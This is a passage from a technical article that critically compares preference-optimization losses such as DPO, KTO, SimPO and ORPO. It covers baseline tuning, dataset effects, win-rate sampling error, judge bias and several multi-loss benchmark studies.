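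Tuning that baseline takes less computing time than the 11,849 hours might suggest. For the 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, Mahadik and colleagues needed 169 processor-hours to train all nine settings and 86 to evaluate them, including checks at intermediate points. That is about 32 hours on a machine with eight H100s. Much of the training is also avoidable. On Dolci, the ranking of settings after 30% of a run correlated with the final ranking at 0.76 to 0.90 for models up to 8 billion parameters, and at 0.63 for 14 billion. At 4 billion, the setting that ranked first after 30% also ranked first at the end. Running nine settings to 30% and finishing only the best takes the equivalent of 3.4 full runs instead of nine.

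## What variant papers hold fixed

The method sections of variant papers show how much tuning the baselines received. In a controlled comparison, only the loss changes. Every method starts from the same model, trains on the same pairs, gets a comparable search for good settings and is scored by the same judge. The table applies these criteria to the tests of KTO in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) and of SimPO by Meng and colleagues. The two papers are examples, too few to show how common either practice is.

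| | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Seven Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, later Mistral 7B and Llama 3 | Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each as a base model after SFT and as a released chat model |
| Preference data | A mixture of Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP, with UltraFeedback in later tests | UltraFeedback for the base models, new responses to its prompts for the chat models |
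| DPO's learning rate | Borrowed from the original DPO paper | Best of four, from 3e-7 to 1e-6 |
| DPO's β | 0.1, reported as best in most settings | Best of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Settings for the new loss | Same learning rate and β as DPO by default, with other values tested separately | Same four learning rates, with 12 combinations of β and γ |
| Baseline scores | Rerun | Rerun, with a possible exception for ORPO |
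| Scores reported | One per model and method | One per model and method |
| Judge | GPT-4, comparing answers with the SFT targets | GPT-4 Turbo, and also GPT-4 on MT-Bench |
| Error estimates | 90% intervals and a correction for multiple comparisons | Standard deviations for AlpacaEval 2, 95% intervals for Arena-Hard |

### A baseline with borrowed settings

Ethayarajh and colleagues ran both KTO and DPO at an existing DPO learning rate to keep the comparison even. This may have hurt KTO more than DPO, since they also report that KTO's best rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's. The comparison doesn't show how well DPO would have done at a rate chosen for these models and datasets.

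The effect of this gap depends on the benchmark. When both methods started from Zephyr's SFT model and trained on UltraFeedback, DPO scored 40.0% on GSM8K and KTO scored 53.5%. The paper also lists KTO's scores for six other choices of β and λ_D, the weight on desirable responses. They range from 43.0% to 54.0%, all above DPO's single result. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the seven KTO scores range from 30.5% to 52.6%, and DPO's one score is 44.1%. A comparison that tried only λ_D = 0.5 would have shown DPO well ahead on this benchmark.

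Two of the paper's controls are worth copying. KTO splits each preference pair into two examples, which might give it an advantage, so Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained it on only one response per prompt. It still reached 50.0% on GSM8K with half the data. They also corrected their significance tests for the number of comparisons. After the correction, KTO's win rate was significantly higher than DPO's for the Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, but only when neither method followed SFT. Models trained with DPO but without SFT tend to ramble, and developers seldom use DPO that way. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe KTO as competitive with DPO when both follow SFT.

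### An unequal search on equal terms

Meng and colleagues warn that earlier research may have underestimated how much tuning matters and so reported weak baselines. They searched the learning rate separately for every method and every starting model. For one of the Llama models, they tested DPO at five sampling temperatures and used the best one for all methods. The table below gives the number of hyperparameter combinations they listed for each loss, not counting the learning rate, and the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two of the four setups.

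| Loss | Combinations | Mistral, base | Llama 3, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 8.4% | 26.0% |
| DPO | 3 | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| CPO | 3 | 9.8% | 28.9% |
| KTO | 3 | 13.1% | 33.1% |
| IPO | 4 | 11.8% | 35.6% |
| ORPO | 4 | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| RRHF | 4 | 11.6% | 31.3% |
| R-DPO | 12 | 17.4% | 41.1% |
| SimPO | 12 | 21.5% | 44.7% |
| SLiC-HF | 16 | 10.9% | 26.9% |

(RRHF is an older ranking loss that, like SimPO, averages log-probabilities over tokens.)

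With four learning rates, SimPO had up to 48 combinations of settings and DPO had 12. If each run had a random error of 1.5 points, as assumed earlier, the best of 48 equally good runs would beat the best of 12 by 0.9 points on average. If the settings also differed in true quality, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average lead would be 2.0 points. SimPO actually led DPO by 6.4, 5.3, 3.8 and 4.4 points in the four setups, so the extra tries probably explain some of its advantage but not all. SLiC-HF had the most combinations and finished below DPO in every setup.

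The search ranges matter as much as the counts. The highest learning rate tried was 1e-6. That is the lowest value in the main grid of Mahadik and colleagues, who found DPO's best rate to be as high as 4e-6 on UltraFeedback with other models. The range suits KTO even less, since the current version of its paper recommends starting at 5e-6, five times the highest rate tried. KTO's low scores in this table are therefore weak evidence of what it can do, even though every loss got the same four rates. A wider search might also have improved SimPO, because three of the four learning rates and margins chosen for it in the Mistral setups were at the edge of their ranges.

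The exception noted for ORPO is based on matching scores in two papers. Meng and colleagues list a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 12.2% and an MT-Bench score of 7.3 for ORPO on the Mistral base model, and *ORPO* (2024) reports 12.20% and 7.32 for its best Mistral model. Meng and colleagues say that ORPO started from the same SFT model as the other baselines. If so, the match is chance, but the scores would also match if they had evaluated the model that ORPO's developers had already released.

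Rerunning baselines matters because scores don't carry over between papers. Meng and colleagues followed Zephyr's recipe for their Mistral base model, using the same pretrained model, SFT data and preference data as the KTO paper's GSM8K experiment. Their DPO model scored 21.8% on GSM8K, against 40.0% in the KTO paper, and their KTO model scored 38.5%, against 53.5%. The two groups used different settings and put different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. Both found KTO well ahead of DPO, but comparing KTO's 53.5% from one paper with DPO's 21.8% from the other would give a lead of nearly 32 points, about twice what either group measured.

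### Comparisons that change more than the loss

Some of the evidence in variant papers doesn't compare losses. *ORPO* supports its method partly by showing that models with 2.7 and 7 billion parameters beat larger instruction-following models on AlpacaEval. Those models differ in pretraining, data and developers, so the result shows that ORPO can produce a good model, but not that DPO would have produced a worse one. The paper also compares ORPO directly with DPO, using a reward model as the judge, and acknowledges as a limitation that it tests few rival methods.

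The design of MaPPO (Maximum a Posteriori Preference Optimization) should make controlled comparisons easier. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, presents it as an addition to existing losses, including SimPO, IPO and CPO, that needs no new hyperparameters. Each loss can therefore serve as its own baseline, with and without the addition. MaPPO reduces the penalty on a rejected response according to prior knowledge of the rewards. In Lan's example, two answers with rewards of 0.95 and 0.91 are both good, and treating one as simply wrong does harm. DPO uses only the fact that one was preferred. A gain for MaPPO could thus come from the extra information in the reward scores, and a fair baseline would be another loss that uses those scores, such as RPO. Weakening one side of the loss also changes the size of the updates, so identical settings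 may not suit both versions equally well.

### How far data can outweigh the loss

Variant papers need to hold the data fixed because changing it can affect results more than changing the algorithm. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made an early attempt to separate the two effects. They used DPO to train the same SFT model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, on each of 14 preference datasets and averaged each resulting model's scores over six categories of benchmark. The averages ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and three were below the SFT model's 56.8.

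They then trained the model with both DPO and PPO on five of the datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs:

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

Ivison and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, but the best and worst datasets differed by 6.3 points under either algorithm. Switching from DPO to PPO is a much bigger change than switching from DPO to one of its variants, since PPO adds a reward model and online training. Changing only the labels also raised DPO's average by 0.7 points, from 60.3 to 61.0, when they ranked UltraFeedback's responses by the mean of GPT-4's separate grades instead of its single overall score.

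Much of the spread between datasets comes from safety, where the model trained on the newer Chatbot Arena data scored 58.1 and the SFT model 91.8. Without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, the averages range only from 56.2 to 61.0. Ivison and colleagues tried three learning rates and three values of β for DPO on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, then used the best settings for every dataset. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best settings for one dataset can be the worst for another, so part of the apparent data effect may come from using settings that don't suit the other datasets.

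*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, November 2025) is the most thorough study of the data. It kept the loss and settings fixed for each model and trained on five public datasets. One of them, a mixture of preference pairs called ORPO, has no connection with the loss in this experiment. The study tested the models on 14 benchmarks with fixed answers or automatic checks, so it needed no judge model. It also used a reward model to score both responses in every pair. In four of the datasets, the scores matched the recorded preference only 70% to 80% of the time. The "filtered" columns show the results after removing the mismatched pairs.

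| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Filtered | Qwen 2.5 7B | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | – | 56.6 | – |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| ORPO mixture | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |

DPO's gain on the Llama model ranged from almost nothing to nearly four points, depending on the dataset. Filtering the data improved results in all ten cases, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, with less data and the same loss function.

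Djuhera and colleagues then built a mixture, UltraMix, from the five datasets. They kept pairs that had a well-written prompt, a preference the reward model confirmed and a highly scored preferred response, then removed duplicates. This first version had 170,000 pairs and beat TuluDPO only narrowly, with weak results on code and instruction-following. They added examples of the kinds that seemed to be missing, which brought the total to 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. The final mixture scored 56.0 with Llama and 62.1 with Qwen, about 2.1 and 2.5 points above TuluDPO.

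A dataset can benefit from repeated tries just as a loss can. The researchers revised UltraMix after seeing its scores on the benchmarks they then reported, but they tried each of the five competing datasets only once. They also tested UltraMix on six other models, though on the same benchmarks. It beat TuluDPO on all six by 1.1 to 1.9 points, so it still has an advantage, though a smaller one, on models that weren't used in the revisions.

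The fixed settings also favor some datasets. For the Llama and Qwen models, the settings come from the Tülu 3 project, which also created TuluDPO, the source of 81% of UltraMix. One pass over TuluDPO also involves nearly seven times as many updates as one pass over the ORPO mixture, which has about 40,000 pairs. The study's fixed loss is itself a variant, a length-normalized version of DPO with β = 5. For the six additional models, the averages for UltraFeedback and the ORPO mixture are swapped between the paper's summary and detailed tables, so those results can't settle which of the two is better.

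*When Data Is the Algorithm* tested only one loss, so it can't show that data matters more than the loss, despite its title. Meng and colleagues' results on fixed-answer benchmarks are a reason not to assume that it does. For their Mistral base model, the average over six benchmarks ranged from 52.5 with RRHF to 63.4 with KTO, a wider spread than any in the data studies. Most of that spread came from GSM8K, where RRHF scored 4.8% and ORPO scored 42.2%. For the Mistral chat model, the averages for all nine losses were between 64.3 and 65.9. DPO and SimPO scored nearly the same on both models. Comparing the effects of data and loss directly would require training with several losses on several datasets and tuning each combination separately.

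### When the model writes its own training data

In the experiments with chat models, Meng and colleagues used UltraFeedback's prompts but not its responses. They had the starting model write five answers to each prompt, scored them with a small ranking model called PairRM, and took the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as the preference pair. They trained models with all nine losses on these same pairs, so the comparison within each setup is still controlled. The starting model, the responses and the source of the labels all changed between setups, which confounds comparisons between them. The labels alone can make a large difference, since Meng and colleagues report much better results when a stronger reward model ranked the answers.

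Regenerating responses with the starting model changes the effect of the losses. If other models wrote the responses, the policy may give both a very low probability, and changing the ratio between those probabilities may not affect what it normally writes. Training on the policy's own responses acts directly on its usual output. The reference term also works more nearly as intended, because it matches RLHF's KL penalty only on pairs from the current policy. Pairs from the starting model meet that condition at first, but gradually stop meeting it as training changes the policy.

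New responses can even change which answer IPO favors. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* explains that IPO's objective rewards a response's average win rate against the responses in the data. In the earlier example, A beats B 40% of the time and C 99% of the time, while B beats C 85% of the time. A response's win rate against itself counts as 50%. If weak models wrote the data and C makes up half of it, with A and B a quarter each, A's average win rate is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 72%, and B's is 70%. If a better model writes the data and C makes up only a tenth, with A and B sharing the rest equally, A's average falls to 50% and B's to 58%. IPO now favors B instead of A, even though people's preferences haven't changed. When preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, new responses change the sizes of the differences between average win rates but not their order.

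The ranking of methods in Meng and colleagues' results also depends on the setup. On Arena-Hard, DPO ranked second of the nine losses with the Mistral base model and seventh with the chat model, while CPO rose from seventh to first. With Llama 3, SimPO led DPO by 7.5 points for the base model and 1.2 for the chat model. The experiments don't show whether the new responses or the stronger starting model caused these shifts. A variant paper that tested only one setup could accurately report either ranking, depending on which setup it used.

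### Sampling error in a win rate

A win rate over a few hundred prompts has a margin of error, and a difference between two win rates has a larger one. If each verdict is a win or a loss, the standard error of the difference between win rates p₁ and p₂ on the same n prompts is

√( [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)) ] / n )

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' verdicts. Some prompts are easier for both models, which makes ρ positive and the error smaller.

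For the Llama 3 chat model on AlpacaEval 2's 805 instructions, SimPO scored 44.7% and DPO 40.3%. With ρ = 0, the standard error is √((0.247 + 0.241)/805) = 0.0246, or 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, so it runs from −0.4 to 9.2 points. With ρ = 0.3, it narrows to between 0.4 and 8.4. Whether the result counts as significant therefore depends on a correlation that papers rarely report. The same calculation for the four setups gives:

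| Setup | SimPO's lead over DPO | 95% interval, ρ = 0 | 95% interval, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 6.4 | 2.6 to 10.2 | 3.2 to 9.6 |
| Mistral, chat | 5.3 | 0.9 to 9.7 | 1.6 to 9.0 |
| Llama 3, base | 3.8 | −0.1 to 7.7 | 0.5 to 7.1 |
| Llama 3, chat | 4.4 | −0.4 to 9.2 | 0.4 to 8.4 |

The intervals are approximate because they ignore the judge's graded verdicts and the length control. Four leads in the same direction are stronger evidence than any one of them, though they aren't independent, because all four come from the same prompts. Sampling error is therefore a poor explanation for SimPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2, but it could easily explain the 1.2-point lead on Arena-Hard, where 500 prompts give an interval of about −4.6 to 7.0.

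KTO's results on OpenAssistant data are a closer case, with Ethayarajh and colleagues reporting win rates of 65.2% for KTO and 60.0% for DPO, each with a 90% interval of nearly 4 points either way. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.0 to 11.4 points. Many variant papers claim improvements of only a point or two, which need far more prompts to detect. Distinguishing 42% from 40% with 95% confidence requires about 4,700 prompts if ρ is 0 and about 3,300 if ρ is 0.3.

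These intervals cover only the choice of prompts. They don't include differences between training runs, nor the possibility that the judge is wrong.

### Errors that come from the judge

Random mistakes by a judge make differences look smaller. If the judge reverses the correct verdict with probability e, a true win rate p appears as e + (1 − 2e)p. With e = 0.25, a real lead of 10 points shows up as 5, and detecting it takes roughly four times as many prompts. Such mistakes seem to be common. Djuhera and colleagues cite figures of only 59% to 68% for agreement between UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels and human judgements. Their own reward model disagreed with about a quarter of those labels, even though its training data included UltraFeedback. Some of this disagreement reflects pairs of nearly equal quality, on which people would also disagree with one another.

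Systematic preferences are more dangerous because they can reverse a ranking. With the Mistral chat model, CPO beat DPO by 3.9 points on AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate, 28.8% to 24.9%, but lost by 3.0 points under length control, 23.8% to 26.8%. CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, and Meng and colleagues suspect that this also explains CPO's first place on Arena-Hard, which was scored without length control.

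Bias toward style is harder to remove than bias toward length. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, the instruction-following average, which includes AlpacaEval, ranged from 43.4 to 52.8 across the 14 datasets, while factual knowledge ranged only from 54.7 to 55.7. They also found that training longer with PPO could keep raising AlpacaEval scores while accuracy on GSM8K and on verifiable instructions fell. The average difference between PPO and DPO was 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.7 over all categories, so a paper that tested only chat would have reported an effect about five times as large.

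Scores also depend on the version of the judge. Meng and colleagues graded the same MT-Bench answers with GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The Mistral base model trained with DPO scored 7.3 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 Turbo, a bigger difference than between any two losses. With GPT-4 as the judge, SimPO and DPO tied in all four setups. Meng and colleagues say MT-Bench can't separate the methods because it has only 80 questions and each answer is graded on its own.

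Model judges are still of some use. When Ethayarajh and colleagues had people compare KTO and DPO on OpenAssistant prompts, KTO won by a larger margin than it did with GPT-4 as the judge. The two newer judges in Mahadik and colleagues' 2026 study also agreed closely with each other, except on the smallest model.

### The same 805 instructions

KTO, ORPO, SimPO and MaPPO all have AlpacaEval 2 scores. Meng and colleagues also encourage others to adopt their four setups, and sharing models, data and tests makes papers easier to compare. The drawback is that researchers keep choosing between methods on the same 805 AlpacaEval 2 instructions. If 50 groups each tested an equally good loss with a random error of 1.5 points, we would expect the best score to be 3.4 points above the average by chance.

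New training seeds don't remove the luck that comes from the test prompts. Researchers also learn which changes raise the score and carry them into their next method, even when they never train on the test prompts. Meng and colleagues' appendix on tuning doesn't describe a separate set of prompts for choosing the settings.

The best model in the SimPO paper, trained from Gemma 2 9B, reached a length-controlled win rate of 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.1% for the original Gemma model and 55.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. It was also tested externally on Chatbot Arena, where users write the prompts and vote on the answers. It ranked 25th there, up from 36th for the original model. The users' votes confirm that training improved the model, but they don't support the idea that it had overtaken GPT-4 Turbo. Because the comparison is with the starting model, it also doesn't show how much of the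 gain DPO would have produced on the same data.

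## What controlled comparisons found

Papers that introduce variants rarely show how much of the gain comes from the loss itself. Several groups, most with no new loss of their own to promote, have therefore compared many losses in a single code base. They disagree about which loss is best, largely because they used different settings and tests.

The earliest evidence came from projects whose main aim was not to compare variants. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Falcon model on the steps of GSM8K solutions, using copies with randomly altered digits as the rejected responses. DPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.4% after SFT to 58.9%, and outperformed KTO and ORPO. Also in 2024, the Tülu 3 project compared DPO with SimPO and a length-normalized DPO, and chose the length-normalized version for its released models.

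### Eight losses under one search

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, ICML 2026) is the most careful comparison for chat models. It compares four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four pointwise ones (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). ASFT is related to ORPO but scores each response's log-odds separately. In the main chat experiments, every model went through SFT on about 208,000 conversations and then preference training on UltraFeedback. The hyperparameter search covered at least six values of β for each loss and usually three or four learning rates. The experiments took 651 GPU-days in total.

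ASFT and ORPO are both single-stage methods, so Gorbatovski and colleagues removed the SFT term from each and ran SFT first. In a test using only UltraFeedback, this raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. When they kept the SFT term but started from the SFT model, ORPO reached only 13.4%, so the improvement came from dropping the term rather than from the extra stage of training.

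They also gave both losses a β, which neither has in its original form. With o = log[p/(1 − p)] for the log-odds of a response, ASFT's preference term becomes

−log σ(βo_w) − log σ(−βo_l)

In the earlier example, p was 0.30 for the preferred response and 0.22 for the rejected one. At β = 1, ASFT pushes the preferred response up about 3.5 times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down, so it behaves much like SFT. At β = 0.1, the ratio is only 1.2. On a summarization task, tuning β raised the win rate by 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 points for ASFT. Tuning any extra setting gives more chances of a lucky score, but luck can't explain a gain as large as ASFT's. On AlpacaEval 2, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gains were 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

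The table shows results for each loss at its best settings. The summarization column gives win rates against reference summaries on 500 Reddit posts, and the mathematics column gives the average score on six tests with fixed answers.

| Loss | Type | Summarization, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
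| SFT only | – | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
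| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

On summarization, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%. With 500 posts, the standard error at these rates is about 1.3 points, so the test can't distinguish the seven. The 3-billion-parameter chat models were also close on AlpacaEval 2.

At 8 billion parameters, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss. The two groups' averages on AlpacaEval 2 differed by 5.1 points, while the best and worst pairwise losses differed by only 1.4. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this gap against the gaps produced by every way of dividing the eight losses into two groups of four. The actual division, one of 70, produced the largest gap, so p = 1/70, or 0.014. That is the smallest p-value this test can give with eight losses, however wide the gap. The test gave the same p-value for all four metrics, two of them from AlpacaEval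 2, but all four were measured on the same eight models, so the results are not independent confirmations.

Matched comparisons are better evidence than the p-value that pairwise losses outperform pointwise ones. ORPO and ASFT use the same score, but only ORPO's loss takes the difference between the two responses' scores, and ORPO led by 7.4 points at 8 billion parameters. Gorbatovski and colleagues also built pairwise and pointwise versions of two other scores and tested them on mathematics. The pairwise version won each time, by 0.2 to 0.3 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 0.9 and 2.4 points with the 14-billion-parameter one. Pairwise versions also did better on chat with a Mistral model.

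Unequal tuning doesn't explain the gap either. In the Llama 8B experiment, each pointwise loss got between 24 and 36 runs, whereas DPO and IPO got 18 and SimPO, which had a single learning rate, got 7. However, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest learning rate in the search, so a lower rate might have helped them.

The order within the pairwise group is much less certain. Each score is the best from a grid of single runs, selected on the same benchmark reported in the table. ORPO has the highest score on AlpacaEval 2, but the average of its three best runs is 25.7%, below DPO's 26.2%. SimPO's lead over DPO is 0.8 points, compared with 3.8 in Meng and colleagues' experiment with a Llama base model. The two experiments used different versions of Llama and searched different values of β for DPO. The best value here was 0.003, but Meng and colleagues tried nothing below 0.01.

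### Why pairwise losses might do better

Gorbatovski and colleagues trace the gap to what they call prompt bias, where some prompts have higher scores than others for all their responses. This doesn't affect a pairwise loss, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves their difference unchanged, but it does affect a pointwise loss. Suppose a model scores the preferred response at 3 and the rejected one at 1. With ASFT's loss at β = 1, the slope with respect to a shift in both scores is σ(3) − 1 + σ(1) = 0.68. The loss therefore falls if both scores drop, and the model uses some of its capacity to move them even though the ranking was already right.

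Experiments on tiny networks with one to eight hidden units, each repeated 1,000 times, tested how prompt bias affects the losses. When the data had no prompt bias, all the losses ranked responses equally well. With bias, pairwise losses did better in networks of about three units, and the difference vanished above four. By analogy, a very small model can't learn the hard pairs under any loss, a large one can both learn them and remove the bias, and a model in between can do only one of the two. Measurements on the 8-billion-parameter models are consistent with this, since more prompt bias remained after pairwise training.

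The explanation is hard to test because it has no criterion, set in advance, for which tasks count as intermediate in difficulty. It requires summarization to be easy and chat with a 3-billion-parameter model to be hard, but those classifications are based on the results themselves.

The tuned settings raise another difficulty. Cal-DPO's best β at 8 billion parameters was 0.0003, which sets targets of +1,667 and −1,667 for the two log-ratios. If the log-ratios are −50 and −150, Cal-DPO pushes the preferred response up only 13% harder than it pushes the rejected one down, so there is little net pressure to shift both in the same direction. But Cal-DPO concentrates less on badly ranked pairs than DPO does. DPO at its own best β pushes a pair 35% harder when the gap between the log-ratios is −100 than when it is +100, while for Cal-DPO the difference is 6%. Some of the pairwise advantage may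 come from DPO's heavier weighting of badly ranked pairs.

### Twenty losses and five seeds

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, was more critical of variants. Li built OXRL, a framework with 51 training algorithms, and ran about 240 experiments on Qwen 2.5 models. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to GSM8K training problems, and GSM8K was also the main test. In the largest experiment, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five random seeds for each. DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven alternatives had higher averages, led by ORPO at 53.9%, but none was significantly better than DPO. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

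This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because five seeds can detect only a large difference. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. If a rival's scores vary as much, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

2.3 · √(2/5) ≈ 1.45 points

Li corrected for 19 comparisons by requiring p < 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. With five runs on each side, a difference has to reach 6.2 points, or about 4.3 standard errors, to pass. ORPO gained 4.1 points, about two-thirds of that threshold. For an 80% chance of passing, the true gain would have to be about 7.5 points. ORPO's scores varied less, which shrinks the standard error, but Welch's t-test, which Li used, requires more standard errors when the spreads are unequal, so the threshold stays near 6 points.

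Li writes that the design has 80% power to detect a gain of 1 point, but with this spread, that would take about 150 seeds for each loss. Taken alone, ORPO's gain has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 6.9 points. The experiment therefore makes a gain of 10 points over DPO unlikely for any of these losses at these settings, but it can't rule out the gains of a point or two that most variant papers claim, or even a gain of four.

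Li also found that OXRL had not passed the seed to the component that shuffles the training data, so runs with different seeds were identical. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% three times. After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods at this size with three seeds each. DPO averaged 49.1% instead of 51.2%, and SimPO averaged 38.7% instead of 43.4%.

It is unclear how far the bug affected the 20-loss experiment. Li reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended training with identical loss values for all five seeds, yet the results list a spread of at least 0.6 points in accuracy for each of the 12. Identical models should have given identical answers, since the test always took the most likely token. Which gains count as significant depends on which spread is right. In the retrained runs, DPO's standard deviation was below 1 point. If DPO and each rival had a standard deviation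 of 0.75 points in the larger experiment, five seeds could detect a gain of about 2 points, and ORPO's gain would count as significant. IPO was also 3.2 points ahead of DPO in the retrained runs, and the worst IPO run scored above the best DPO run. That fits badly with Li's estimate that the choice of loss is worth about 1 point.

None of the 20 losses was tuned. Li says that they ran with their published defaults, but SimPO ran with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which set an extreme target gap and which its developers don't recommend. KTO ran at a learning rate of 1e-6, a fifth of the value its developers suggest. SimPO's deficit, the only significant result in the experiment, is therefore better evidence about the setting than about the loss.

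Li also trained on only one task. On MATH, a set of competition problems, five of the methods differed by 0.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 19.3 on GSM8K. They also differed by about 0.5 on three tests of general knowledge and common sense. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task a model trains on. But every trained model scored within 0.3 points of the untrained one on the general tests, so those tests couldn't show much difference between training methods.

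### SimPO's rise from worst to best

In Li's most surprising result, SimPO ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters but first at 7 billion, while SFT fell from first to last among the offline methods. The GSM8K scores below use two scoring rules. The strict rule requires answers in a prescribed format, and the flexible rule accepts others.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
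| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under the flexible rule, SimPO drops from first place to fourth, 4 points behind DPO. Although the flexible rule is more lenient, the test software applies it by taking the last number in a response, so a model that gives the right answer and then writes more numbers can pass the strict test and fail the flexible one. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal, but still recommends SimPO for models of 7 billion parameters or more.

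The strict result is also fragile. SimPO led DPO by 2.0 points on 1,319 questions, which is within the 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points, assuming the two models' results are independent. The 7-billion-parameter runs were done before the seed fix, so each method effectively has one run. Li trained these models with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices instead of all the weights, but LoRA made little difference in a check at 3 billion parameters.

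A second experiment at the same scale gave the opposite result. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight losses on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained for mathematics, and SimPO had the lowest GSM8K score, 78.9% against 83.0% for DPO. They started from the base model and Li started from the instruction-tuned one, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, SimPO's advantage at this size disappeared when either the answer format or the training recipe changed.

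### A broad search with a weak judge

The largest comparison by number of runs is *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), by Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google. It covers about 3,500 training runs on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The paper counts 17 algorithms, though its results list 18, ranging from DPO and its variants to reinforcement learning methods from the 1990s. Each algorithm had three settings with up to three values each, which the team chose after consulting the methods' developers.

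They trained on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then had a 7-billion-parameter judge compare each model with the SFT model on 200 prompts. The win rates for the methods most relevant here were:

| Method | Summarization | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
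| GPO | 64% | 49% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

Spangher and colleagues name IPO among the methods that did consistently well, but on helpfulness and harmlessness it ranked thirteenth of the 18 and did no better than the SFT model. It scored 18 points below DPO, well beyond the sampling error of about 9 points either way.

This version of DPO collected new preferences during training, as GRPO and REINFORCE do, so its score here is not evidence about the offline loss. The judge was right only about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, even a model better than the SFT model on every prompt would win only about 70% of comparisons. Several of the best methods already win about that often, so the test can hardly rank them. Most methods did best at the lowest learning rate tested, 1e-7, which suggests that some needed a lower one.

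### Taking the variants apart

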